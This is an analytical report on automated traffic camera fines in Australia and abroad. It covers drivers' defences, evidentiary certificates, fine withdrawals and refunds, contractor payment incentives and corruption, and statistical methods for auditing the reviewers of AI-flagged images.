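Western Australia's camera offences are often described as strict liability, meaning the prosecution need not prove that the driver intended the offence or knew of it. But the criminal codes of both Queensland and Western Australia excuse someone who acted on an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts. The driver must point to some evidence of such a mistake, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt.

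The picture in Burton's case showed the belt under the passenger's arm, but it did not show when the passenger had moved it or what Burton believed about it. If he had a valid excuse, the fine was wrongful even though everyone read the image correctly. An authority could avoid many such fines by first asking the driver for an explanation, or by sending a warning instead when a passenger's belt is buckled but out of place.

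A magistrate's decision does not bind other courts, but Magee said that the prosecution would "have some difficulty" in any case where the passenger's belt remained fastened.

The other dismissal reported that year is much less certain. In *'Unreliable'*, Cardinal (2026) reports that a New South Wales court dismissed a phone fine of A$410 because the prosecution could not prove that the driver was touching the phone. The account comes from a media statement by Singh, who represented the driver. The statement is good evidence that his client won, but the only evidence of the picture's quality is his description.

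### Did prosecutors drop the contested cases?

In September 2026, reports that police in Western Australia had abandoned hundreds of seatbelt prosecutions raised the same issue on a larger scale. WhichCar reported that police were struggling to prove that drivers knew their passengers were not properly belted. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, quoted in the same article, confirmed that prosecutors were dropping fines and points when motorists offered "reasonable defences", and said some cases had "no reasonable prospect" of conviction. He added that this did not mean everyone could make up a story.

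The evidence that police drop cases is stronger than the evidence for how many they have dropped. Julie Freeman, the opposition's spokesperson on road safety, asked for the number in parliament. In *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (Freeman, 2026), she says the minister declined to give a figure because of "the complexity of the question". The figure of "hundreds" therefore comes from press reports and a political opponent.

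WhichCar also reports that by then drivers had overturned about 5,700 of 81,000 seatbelt fines, or 7%. The counts behind this figure and April's 3.8% may not be comparable. The Sydney Morning Herald had already reported 5,237 withdrawals in April, apparently including speeding and phone fines. If the 5,700 continues that broader count, the share of seatbelt fines withdrawn may have risen by much less than the difference between 3.8% and 7%.

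### The price of a court hearing

In Western Australia, a driver who chooses court must leave the fine unpaid and sign a form accepting that they may receive a summons and "incur potential legal costs", according to the WA Department of Transport. In New Zealand, according to NZTA's *Ask for a safety camera court hearing*, a driver who chooses court can no longer dispute the notice with the agency, and the court may set a higher or lower penalty.

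The prosecution has to prove an Australian traffic offence beyond reasonable doubt, but few drivers have a financial reason to contest a fine. Someone with a 70% chance of defeating a A$550 fine saves A$385 on average, before legal fees and lost pay. A lawyer could easily cost more than that. Guessing Headlights' *Woman Wins Year-Long Court Battle Fighting Unfair Seatbelt Ticket* describes a family whose bill for fighting a fine of about A$1,200 passed A$6,000 before they won. Burton had no lawyer, but his case took eight months and three court appearances, according to a television report on Dailymotion. Distance also adds to the cost. Tindale, who lives in Canberra, writes in *Who knew wearing my hair in a bun could save me $423?* that she has to contest her fine in another state's court.

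Court cases are rare. By December 2025, SA Police (2025) had laid 548 charges over phone-camera offences. The same cameras produced 46,476 fines in the 2024–25 financial year alone, according to HeadTopics' *8000 South Australian Speeding Fines Withdrawn Due to Camera Testing Compliance*. At most about 1.2% of fines led to a charge, and some of those drivers may simply not have paid, rather than chosen to contest the fine. Demerit points can give drivers more reason to go to court, since a driver close to losing a licence has far more than A$550 at stake.

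### Certificates and the working camera

Under ordinary rules of evidence, each speeding fine might require the prosecution to call the person who tested the camera, the engineer who understood it and the official who processed the picture. Many legislatures avoid this by allowing an evidentiary certificate, a signed document whose contents the court accepts unless the driver rebuts them. The New York technician's certificate is an example. A certificate might state that the camera was an approved type and that a technician had tested it on a particular date. The court then presumes that the camera was working.

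The presumption makes a speeding fine hard to contest. A driver may remember doing 60, but a magistrate will usually prefer a certified reading of 74. A certificate helps the prosecution less in phone and seatbelt cases. NSW legislation allows photographs from approved devices as evidence of seatbelt offences, but the camera's approval does not prove that a dark rectangle is a phone or that a belt is missing. The magistrate can look at the picture and disagree with the reviewer.

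The presumption also holds only if the authority meets certain conditions, and drivers have won by showing that it did not. In March 2018 a red-light camera in Adelaide recorded David Woolmer turning right when the arrow had allegedly been red for less than a second. State law required monthly tests. The technician admitted that he had never directly tested the sensors in the turning lane, but the trial magistrate excused this because such a test would be dangerous at a busy junction. On appeal, Justice Greg Parker of the state's Supreme Court held that a legal requirement still applies when it is difficult to meet. According to *South Australia Cancels Dubious Red Light Camera Tickets* (2020), the authorities then stopped pursuing unpaid fines dating from before they changed the tests.

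### Access to the data behind a reading

A driver who wants to challenge the measurement itself needs evidence of a camera error, and the authority or its contractor usually holds that evidence. Courts in California and Germany have approached this problem differently.

In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court considered a red-light citation from Inglewood. A police officer explained the system, and the prosecution relied on photographs, a 12-second video and the time and signal data printed on the images. Carmen Goldsmith objected that the officer could not vouch for equipment maintained by a private company, Redflex. She also argued that the printed data were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true.

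The court rejected both arguments. Hearsay rules apply to statements by people, and a machine had generated the data. California law also presumes that a printed image accurately represents the stored image. A driver can remove the presumption with evidence that the printout is inaccurate or unreliable, and the prosecution must then prove its accuracy. Goldsmith had offered no such evidence.

German courts also presume that an approved speed camera is accurate if the police used it correctly, unless there are specific signs of an error. The Federal Constitutional Court kept this rule in November 2020. But drivers cannot find such signs without data, so the court held that the right to a fair trial generally includes access to information that the authority holds outside the case file, such as raw measurement data and the device's maintenance records. Drivers must ask in good time for specific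 information that is connected to the allegation and could matter to the defence. The authority cannot refuse merely because it expects them to find nothing.

Goldsmith decided whether a court may accept the machine's output, while the German decision concerned what a driver may inspect to dispute it. A legal system could adopt both rules, which would make the presumption fairer. Outside experts found errors in Germany's Leivtec XV3, which supports the German court's reasoning.

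However, the German right of access covers only data that exist, and in 2023 the Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint arguing that devices must store raw data. Few people could interpret such data without an expert, who might charge more than the fine, but one expert report can help every driver recorded by the same model of device. For a phone fine, the most useful material is simply all the frames from both camera angles at full resolution.

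### South Australia's badly timed tests

In November 2026, South Australia Police announced that they were withdrawing 8,383 unpaid mobile speed camera fines, worth about A$4.7 million, and 13 court cases. They said they would not refund the 70,184 drivers who had already paid. HeadTopics' *SA Police withdraw 8,383 mobile speed camera fines worth $4.7 million*, a summary produced partly with AI from press reports, quotes the statement by Acting Assistant Commissioner Scott Fitzgerald.

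State regulations allowed police to test a camera on the day of use or the day before, and police followed them. But the relevant Australian Standard requires a test at the start of each operation, and an evidentiary certificate is valid only if this requirement is met. The conflict emerged when prosecutors withdrew a case against a motorcyclist whom a camera had allegedly recorded at 168 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. Police changed the procedure on 29 October, and the withdrawals go back to 6 November 2025.

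Fitzgerald said that drivers had undoubtedly committed the offences and that the accuracy of the cameras was not in question. This claim is plausible, although the police have an interest in making it. A camera that passes tests on Monday and Wednesday was probably accurate on Tuesday, even if the timing of the tests did not meet the standard. The police could support the claim by publishing the results of the tests done before and after each operation.

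The fault was therefore a defect of proof, since the speeds may all have been right but the police could no longer prove them with a certificate. A factual error, by contrast, means the allegation itself is false. In Singapore, for example, a contractor replacing hardware set three cameras to enforce 70 km/h on a road where the limit was 80. The police voided 1,523 tickets, removed the points and promised refunds without requiring drivers to apply, according to The Straits Times' *TP to void demerit points, refund motorists*.

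### Drivers who had already paid

| Fault | Unpaid or contested fines | Paid fines |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore: wrong speed limit in the cameras | Voided | Refunded, points removed |
| South Australia: tests at the wrong time | 8,383 withdrawn | 70,184 stand |
| Canberra: seatbelts missing from the approval document | Drivers may dispute them or seek withdrawal | About 6,500 stand, with points |

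Refunds are most clearly justified after a factual error, because the state has taken money for an offence that did not happen. England offered redress on this basis after its variable-speed-limit fault. In such cases, the fact that a driver paid the fine is weak evidence of an offence, since few people can tell that a camera used the wrong limit.

When the proof behind a fine is defective, the authority can reasonably reply that a driver who was speeding has lost nothing they were entitled to keep. Canberra's officials took this position when they discovered that a legal document covering their cameras mentioned phones but not seatbelts, which put about 13,000 fines in doubt. Josh Rynehart, head of Access Canberra, which handles the fines, told WhichCar that the question was whether a court would admit the evidence, "not whether the evidence is correct".

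But this does not justify treating two people who drove at the same speed past the same camera differently because one paid sooner. In South Australia, drivers who paid promptly lost the money and kept any demerit points, while those who delayed escaped both. The paid fines came to about A$39 million, if they averaged the same as the unpaid ones. The rule also gives the authority little reason to test carefully, because the mistake cost it only 11% of the fines. Most drivers have usually paid by the time a fault is found. After an earlier problem with a camera at Leawood Gardens, near Adelaide, 9,959 of its 10,670 notices were already final, according to Fully Loaded.

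Refunding every fine after a minor procedural lapse would be expensive and would reward tens of thousands of drivers who had probably been speeding. A compromise would be to let drivers reopen a paid fine for a limited period after the authority announces a defect. Drivers who had originally disputed the offence could then obtain the test records, and the authority would keep the fine if it could prove the speed by other means.

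Western Australia's passenger fines do not fit neatly into either category, because the pictures were often accurate but some drivers had a defence that would have succeeded if they had raised it. Freeman asks what the government will say to people who paid while others had "identical fines withdrawn". The defence depends on what each driver believed and could reasonably have noticed, so the department could not simply refund all the fines as errors, even though they may look identical. It could invite drivers who paid for a passenger's misplaced belt to explain what happened. To check their accounts, it would have to keep the pictures and let those drivers see them again.

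## Auditing the reviewers, the contractor and the agency

A driver who successfully challenges a fine learns that it was wrong, but rarely learns who made the mistake. A manufacturer wrote the software, an agency chose the threshold, a contractor's employee passed the image on, and an officer confirmed it. Without a record of what each of them did, they can all blame one another.

### Who answers for a wrongful fine

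The driver should not have to work out who was at fault. The authority that issued the fine made the legal decision, so it can return the money before settling the cost with its contractor. Maryland's speed-camera statute, published in Counsel Stack's *§ 21-809*, requires each program to appoint one official to handle drivers' requests for review. The official must review a citation if the recipient asks in time, and must void it if it rests on a technical error. The official may not work for the contractor or take part in the ordinary review of citations.

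To prevent a repeat, the authority does need to know where the mistake arose, and that takes different records for different faults.

| Fault | Who could have prevented it | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags wallets as phones | Manufacturer, and the agency that approved the software | Software version, score and threshold for each flag |
| Screening passes on an image without an offence | Contractor or its subcontractor | Each employee's decision and the images they saw |
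| Officer confirms a picture of an empty hand | Officer, and the agency if it allowed too little time | Officer's identity and time spent on the case |
| Camera applies the wrong speed limit | Whoever entered or checked the setting | Dated logs of the camera settings and the sign |
| Evidence file omits a fact the officer needed | Agency that specified the file | Copy of the file as the officer saw it |

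More than one party can be responsible for a mistaken fine. An officer who confirms phone use from a picture of an empty hand has made a mistake, but the agency shares the blame if it allowed only a few seconds for each image.

The party that bears the cost of a mistake may have little power to prevent it. In Victoria, the police bear the cost if a contested fine fails in court, but the Department of Justice and Community Safety manages the contract with Jenoptik, which subcontracts part of the image checking. Similarly, Queensland's revenue office decides on fines, but the transport department holds the vendor's contract and relays that office's feedback to the vendor.

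### Queensland's weekly checks

The Queensland Audit Office credits the transport department with several controls over its phone and seatbelt cameras. An oversight board meets regularly, and each risk has a named owner. The vendor's contract sets accuracy targets for the software that selects photographs for human review, and the department discusses the results with the vendor every quarter. These controls add to the two final reviewers and the weekly comparison of the software's results with human assessments.

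The usefulness of the weekly comparison depends on which images the department picks. In 2024, about 130 of every 10,000 software assessments went to a person, and five or six ended in a fine. In a random sample of 10,000, the software and the human assessors could agree 99.9% of the time and still disagree about every image that led to a fine. To protect drivers, the sample has to include many more of the images that reviewers accepted.

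The department also uses the weekly results to train the software, as Tony Guerrero of the audit office told a committee in the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). This should make the software more accurate, but the software could also learn any mistake that the human assessors make consistently. The department then needs separate images to test the new version, because the software has already trained on the old ones.

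The Queensland Audit Office's main criticism was that the department had not completed a full ethical risk assessment, a structured review of how a system might treat people unfairly or leave nobody accountable. The department had assessed privacy, discrimination and some other risks before a state policy began requiring the full assessment in September 2024, but a year later it still had not completed one. It also had no central list of the AI systems it used. The department accepted the recommendations and said work had begun.

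James Lister, who chaired the committee, described a problem that such an assessment might have found. Constituents had complained to him that they were fined for not wearing a seatbelt despite carrying a doctor's letter that excused them. He said roadside police had accepted such letters for decades, but drivers now apparently needed a new certified form. This is Lister's recollection, and the Auditor-General referred him to the department for details. If he is right, both reviewers could have judged the picture correctly and still fined somebody with a medical reason not to wear a belt. The department could have prevented this by asking, before it switched the cameras on, who may lawfully travel without a belt.

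### Victoria's missing software record

Jenoptik has to meet 21 performance targets in Victoria, including taking clear and usable images of at least 95% of passing cars. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office found that the department checks some targets by sampling Jenoptik's data, but relies on Jenoptik's own figures for others. If Jenoptik's results got worse on a target the department doesn't check itself, the department might not find out. The auditors did not accuse Jenoptik of misreporting, and the department has agreed to verify the figures independently.

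The department tests new software more carefully, because a separate company runs the tests instead of Jenoptik. In March 2024 the department approved a change after such a test, and Jenoptik tried the new software on two cameras. The department has no record of what happened after May 2024, so it could not be certain which version was in use from March 2024 until December 2025. That December, it approved another version, and Jenoptik installed it on every camera.

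At the program's average of about 7,000 fines a month, police issued nearly 150,000 in those 21 months. The gap does not make the fines wrongful, since people had reviewed the images. But if drivers found a cluster of mistakes from that period, the department would struggle to establish whether a software change had caused them or which other drivers it had affected. Automatically saving the software's version number with every flag would solve this at almost no cost.

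Privacy rules also limit what auditors can check later. Victoria's operators must delete an image within 30 days if a person rejects it, or within six months if they need it for monitoring. The department kept some images longer while assessing the software's accuracy, and told the auditors it had done so to answer a request from another of their audits. Jenoptik's backup system had been keeping images for seven years. The deadlines protect drivers who did nothing wrong, but auditors who want to know what reviewers rejected have to take a sample within months.

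### Payment by the ticket or by the month

Suppose a contractor earns $10 for every fine and spends 50 cents on forwarding an image. An image with only a 20% chance of ending in a fine is worth $2 on average, so the contractor profits by sending doubtful cases to the officer. Under a flat monthly fee, it earns nothing extra by forwarding them, but it loses nothing if its staff hurry or reject real offences. A flat fee therefore works well only with accuracy targets that someone other than the contractor checks.

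A flat fee can also shift the incentive to issue more tickets from the contractor to the agency. Chevy Chase Village in Maryland collected $304,363 from its speed cameras in the year to June 2025 and paid its contractor $236,520, according to the Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission's *Speed Monitoring Systems* (2025). If that payment were fixed and revenue fell by 41% because drivers slowed down, the village would collect about $180,000 and need more tickets to cover a loss of about $57,000.

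Maryland law forbids contractors' fees that depend on the number of tickets issued or paid. The published payments work out, to the nearest cent, to $6.00 per ticket issued in Baltimore County, $4.00 in Bladensburg and $10.00 in Church Hill. A per-ticket charge would produce round figures like these. The commission does not give the contract terms, so the figures do not prove a breach, but they are a good reason for an auditor to read the contracts. College Park's payments come to exactly $9,010 per camera per month, which looks like a flat fee.

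Two American bills from 2026 would further limit how contractors are paid. The Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 654* (2026) would bar certain commissions and per-ticket fees in new or renewed contracts. The Colorado General Assembly's *Changes Automated Vehicle Identification System Usage* would require a flat monthly or hourly payment without bonuses. Hesse already bans payment based on measurement results. Where a temporary lower limit applies, the Colorado bill would also let authorities fine drivers only if they exceeded the road's regular limit. That would have protected the English drivers whom cameras flagged under an outdated limit, but it would also excuse someone who drove at 65 past a temporary 40 sign.

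### The Redflex bribes in Chicago

Even without a per-ticket fee, a contractor earns more by installing more cameras. Redflex, whose equipment Carmen Goldsmith challenged in California, won its first red-light camera contract in Chicago in 2003. Over the next eight years John Bills, a city transportation official, used his influence to expand its business there. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois reports in *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption* that Redflex hired Bills's friend Martin O'Malley as a contractor, and that O'Malley's pay rose as the city added cameras. O'Malley gave Bills envelopes of money over restaurant meals and bought a condominium in Arizona that Bills used as his own.

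Chicago paid Redflex about $25 million between 2004 and 2008, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The city then awarded the company another $33 million without competition, followed by a $66 million deal for nearly 250 more cameras. Bills received $2,000 for each of 384 cameras, a total of $768,000, plus holidays and a Mercedes, according to Prison Legal News' *Red-Light Camera Company to Pay $20 Million Settlement to City of Chicago*. Bills went to prison for ten years, Redflex's chief executive Karen Finley for 30 months and O'Malley for six months. In 2017 Redflex agreed to pay the city $20 million.

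The convictions concern how Redflex won its contracts and do not show that any ticket was wrong. No reviewer could have detected the bribery from an evidence file. An auditor trying to find it would have to ask who decided that the city needed more cameras, whether other companies could bid, and what the contractor paid its consultants to do.

### Maryland's penalty for errors

In Maryland, a contractor owes the agency money if more than 5% of the cases it submits in a year contain technical errors. It must pay at least half of the fine for each erroneous case, plus any refunds the agency has paid. These errors include a mismatched plate, a wrong speed or a picture of a stopped car, so the Baltimore ticket for a car waiting at a red light would count.

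The contractor's liability jumps once errors exceed 5% of submissions. With 100,000 submissions and a $40 fine, a contractor owes nothing under this rule for 5,000 errors but at least $100,020 for 5,001. Under the law, errors are counted before the agency's own review, so the 5% threshold does not limit wrongful fines.

The state also publishes error counts for each program, but the agencies report their own errors. For the year to June 2025, the Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission lists no erroneous citations among Baltimore City's 577,069 and 116 among Baltimore County's 231,992. Charles County reported 1,095 for 30,136 citations, or 3.6%. Its cameras may be worse, or its staff may have looked harder for errors or counted those they caught before sending a ticket. With so many citations, Baltimore City's zero probably reflects how the city counts errors more than how few it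 makes.

Even the Maryland legislature's evaluators had trouble getting case records. The Department of Legislative Services' *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that agencies took several months to supply the records because contractors usually hold them. One agency could supply none because of a dispute with its contractor. An agency can avoid this by writing into the contract that it owns the records and receives a copy of them every month.

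### Testing reviewers with known answers

The evaluators found that agencies dismissed less than 4% of recorded speeding violations. Reviewers may have accepted the rest because the readings were right, or because they had stopped looking closely. An agency could find out with seeded test cases, which have known correct answers and are mixed into the reviewers' ordinary work.

To measure how often a reviewer accepts false flags, the agency needs test cases that it knows are false. It can stage them by sending a driver past the camera with a wallet or an empty hand raised to the ear, or it can reuse pictures from withdrawn fines if it has established what went wrong. If a reviewer receives 200 such cases over several months and accepts ten, the measured error rate is 5%, and the true rate is plausibly between 2.5% and 9%. The agency also has to include staged offences, because a reviewer who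 rejected everything would get every false flag right.

Where two people review each case, the seeded cases should go through both. If the first reviewer accepts 30 of 300 false flags and the second accepts 15 of those 30, the pair lets 5% through, compared with 1% if each accepted 10% independently. The test would replace the invented figure in the earlier Queensland calculation with a measured one.

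Reviewers should not be able to recognise the test cases, and the system must remove any they accept before a notice goes out. Only a few test cases should be used at a time. If one case in 50 at the final stage is normally a false flag and the tests raise that to one in five, officers may become more suspicious and score better than they do in ordinary work.

If the agency assigns cases at random, it can compare officers' rejection rates with little effort. If one officer rejects 17% of 1,000 cases and another rejects 3%, chance cannot explain the difference, and at least one of them is applying the wrong standard. The agency can use the seeded cases to find out which. Setting a target for the rejection rate would do harm, because officers could meet it without looking at the pictures more carefully.

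### Blind second review

In a blind second review, the second reviewer does not know what the first decided. The agency therefore has to include some cases that the first reviewer rejected. If it sent only accepted cases, the second reviewer would know, as the second Dutch officer does, that the first had accepted every one.

The agency can then measure how often the two reviewers agree, but they can agree often by chance. If each accepts 98% of cases at random without looking, they will agree 0.98² + 0.02² = 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. If two reviewers who each accept 98% of cases agree on 97% of them, kappa is (0.97 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.23, where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement.

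### How many fines to re-examine

Neither method directly measures how many issued fines are wrong. To measure this, the agency has to draw a random sample of fines, including those that drivers paid without complaint, and have independent examiners recheck them.

If a share p of all fines is wrongful, the chance that n random fines include no wrongful one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if examiners find no errors in n fines, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of thumb applied earlier to radar tests. With no errors in 300 fines, the limit is 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, the agency needs about 3,000 fines with no errors. These numbers are nearly the same whether the program issues 100,000 fines a year or a million. If the examiners find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 4,700 fines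 to support the same claim.

A good program can still fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, there is only a 22% chance that 3,000 fines will contain no errors. The agency should decide in advance how many more fines to examine if it finds an error, so that it cannot stop whenever the result looks favourable.

Re-examining a sample of fines is affordable. Two examiners who each check the same 3,000 fines, at five minutes per fine, need 500 hours in total. The Victorian audit took 11 months and cost A$780,000, and it did not re-examine a sample of fines.

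The result depends on how many errors the examiners can detect. If they catch 80% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after 3,000 clean fines is 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If they see only the original evidence file, they will catch almost none of the errors caused by a wrong speed limit or timetable, however many fines they check. They could review 3,000 files from the faulty English cameras, find every one consistent and wrongly conclude that the error rate was below 0.1%. To catch these errors, they need information from outside the file, such as the sign's log.

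Random sampling is also poor at finding a fault in a single camera. If one camera produces 30 wrongful fines among a program's 114,000, a random sample of 3,000 fines has a 45% chance of missing all 30. The agency also needs a smaller check of each camera, especially after a change to its software or settings.

### How many wrongful fines are tolerable

Queensland issued 114,000 fines in 2024. At that volume, an error rate of 1% would mean 1,140 wrongful fines a year, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 114. Western Australia's claim that 99% of its infringements were correct would therefore be a weak standard for a program of this size. The tolerable error rate also depends on the penalty. A wrongful civil ticket in Maryland means a $40 fine and lost time for the owner, while a wrongful seatbelt fine in Queensland means A$1,251 and four points, which can bring a driver close to losing a licence.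 A tolerable error rate helps an agency decide how much checking to do, but the agency should still correct every mistake it knows about.

Stricter review prevents some wrongful fines but also lets some offenders go. Suppose 1% of the 114,000 fines are wrongful, and a stricter standard halves that number but also makes reviewers reject 5% of the real offences they now accept. The authority would spare 570 innocent drivers and let off 5,643 offenders, or about ten for each innocent driver. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. He was writing about crimes with far heavier penalties, but by his ratio this trade-off is still reasonable.

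Catching offenders matters because unpunished speeding or phone use can kill someone. Recent evidence on how much the cameras prevent is limited. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services compared violations at nine speed cameras in the state during the first full month of operation and the same month a year later. Monthly violations fell 41%, from 4,326 to 2,536, with declines at eight of the nine cameras. The evaluation did not include similar roads without cameras, so other causes may explain part of the fall. It also did not count crashes.

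Victoria's auditors could not tell how much the phone and seatbelt cameras contribute to road safety. The state's road deaths have risen since the program began, but the available data do not identify which deaths were linked to phones or seatbelts. The department collected no such figures before the program began, and its evaluation now needs four years of data. Nobody can therefore say how many injuries would result if reviewers rejected another 5% of real offences.

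The loss of deterrence is probably small. If a camera and its reviewers now catch 80% of the offenders who pass, the stricter standard would lower that to 76%, and few drivers would notice. Authorities lose much more when people do not pay. The Maryland evaluators found over 1.3 million unpaid citations in data covering about 3.35 million violations. In three jurisdictions, over a third of the unpaid citations had not been referred for enforcement. An authority that worries about deterrence would gain more by collecting those fines than by confirming doubtful pictures.

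### When to stop a camera

Under Maryland's rules, school-zone cameras may operate only on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m., and a picture from a camera with an expired calibration certificate counts as an error. An agency may cancel the contract if the contractor's errors exceed an agreed level. These rules cover known kinds of error, but an agency also needs to decide what to do when it suspects a new one.

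For some faults, one case should be enough to suspend a camera. If the system flags a driver under a school-hours limit outside those hours, or records a speed limit that contradicts the sign log, it is applying the wrong rule, possibly to every driver. The agency should then stop every camera with the same software or setting and withhold unsent notices. National Highways, by contrast, kept sending data to the police for 265 days after the first warning.

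Errors of judgement need a different trigger, because a single misidentified wallet may be bad luck. Suppose a camera leads to 200 fines a month and the agency tolerates an error rate of 0.1%, or one wrongful fine every five months on average. The chance of three or more in one month is about one in 870, so three confirmed errors in a month would be a sensible reason to suspend the camera. An agency with 150 such cameras would suspend about two a year by chance alone, which is a small drawback.

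Someone whose budget does not depend on the fines should have the power to suspend a camera. Before the camera returns to service, engineers should reproduce the fault, repair it and show that the same test no longer triggers it.

### Notices, refunds and published results

Singapore and Alexandria refunded drivers without requiring applications after their cameras applied the wrong rules, but after its badly timed tests, South Australia kept the fines that drivers had paid. An authority could commit in advance to refunding every fine that rests on a factual error. It would use its own records to find all the cases from the affected camera, dates and software version, and write to everyone concerned, including people who had paid or accepted a nomination as the driver. It would then return the money and remove the points. If it waited for applications and only one driver in four applied,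 it would refund 285 of 1,140 wrongful fines.

Some drivers will have lost more than the fine, such as a job that required a licence. The authority cannot know their losses, so they would still have to apply for compensation, but they should not have to prove again that the camera was wrong.

Maryland publishes an unusual amount about its cameras. State law requires an annual report with the number of citations issued and citations voided for errors for each camera, the revenue and the payments to contractors. Agencies must also let the public inspect written complaints about the cameras and the replies. An authority could add the causes of all withdrawals and the results of its seeded tests and random re-examinations, with the number of cases behind each percentage. It could also publish the dates of software changes, so that outsiders could see whether errors rose afterwards.

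Publication still depends on getting the data. Of the 57 Maryland agencies with speed cameras in the year to June 2025, one filed no report, and Montgomery County's police could not supply their figures because of a contractual dispute. An authority could prevent this by making the contractor's monthly payment conditional on delivery of the records, even during a dispute about something else.
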